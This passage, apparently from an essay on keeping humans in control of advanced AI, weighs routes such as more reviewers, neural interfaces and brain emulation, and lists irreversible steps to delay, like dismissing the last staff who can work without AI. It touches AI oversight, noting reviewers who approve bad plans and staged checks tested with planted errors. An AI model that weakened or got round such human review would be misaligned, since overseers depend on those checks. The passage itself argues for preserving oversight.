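Each middle entry describes a partial success and the specific problem that remains. A failure alone doesn't justify moving to the next route, because that route may not fix it. If tired reviewers approve bad plans, the remedy is to employ more reviewers or send them fewer plans. The case for a neural interface is strongest when people already know what they want to do and lose important time conveying it. In the 100-step example, conveying it took up only a small part of each check.

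Before funding the next route, the funder should also apply the six tests of human control to the current one. A staged system that catches nearly every planted error would still be a bad foundation if one company could suddenly change how it works.

Some steps should wait even when the early results are good, because nobody can take them back:

- Surgeons shouldn't implant devices in healthy people for the sake of AI supervision until a trial with existing patients has shown a clear advantage over a screen.
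- Nobody should scan a person destructively until emulations of animals have preserved individual memories and the law protects an upload from editing or deletion.
- Scientists shouldn't create an engineered baby until they can produce healthy animals reliably and the public has agreed to the practice.
- Laboratories shouldn't publish a brain-mapping result that could greatly improve ordinary AI until outside reviewers have weighed that risk.
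- An organization shouldn't dismiss the last people who can do the work without AI until it has run without them for a trial period and shown that it can bring them back.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook because it needs no surgery or scientific breakthrough, and a manager could do it today to save money.
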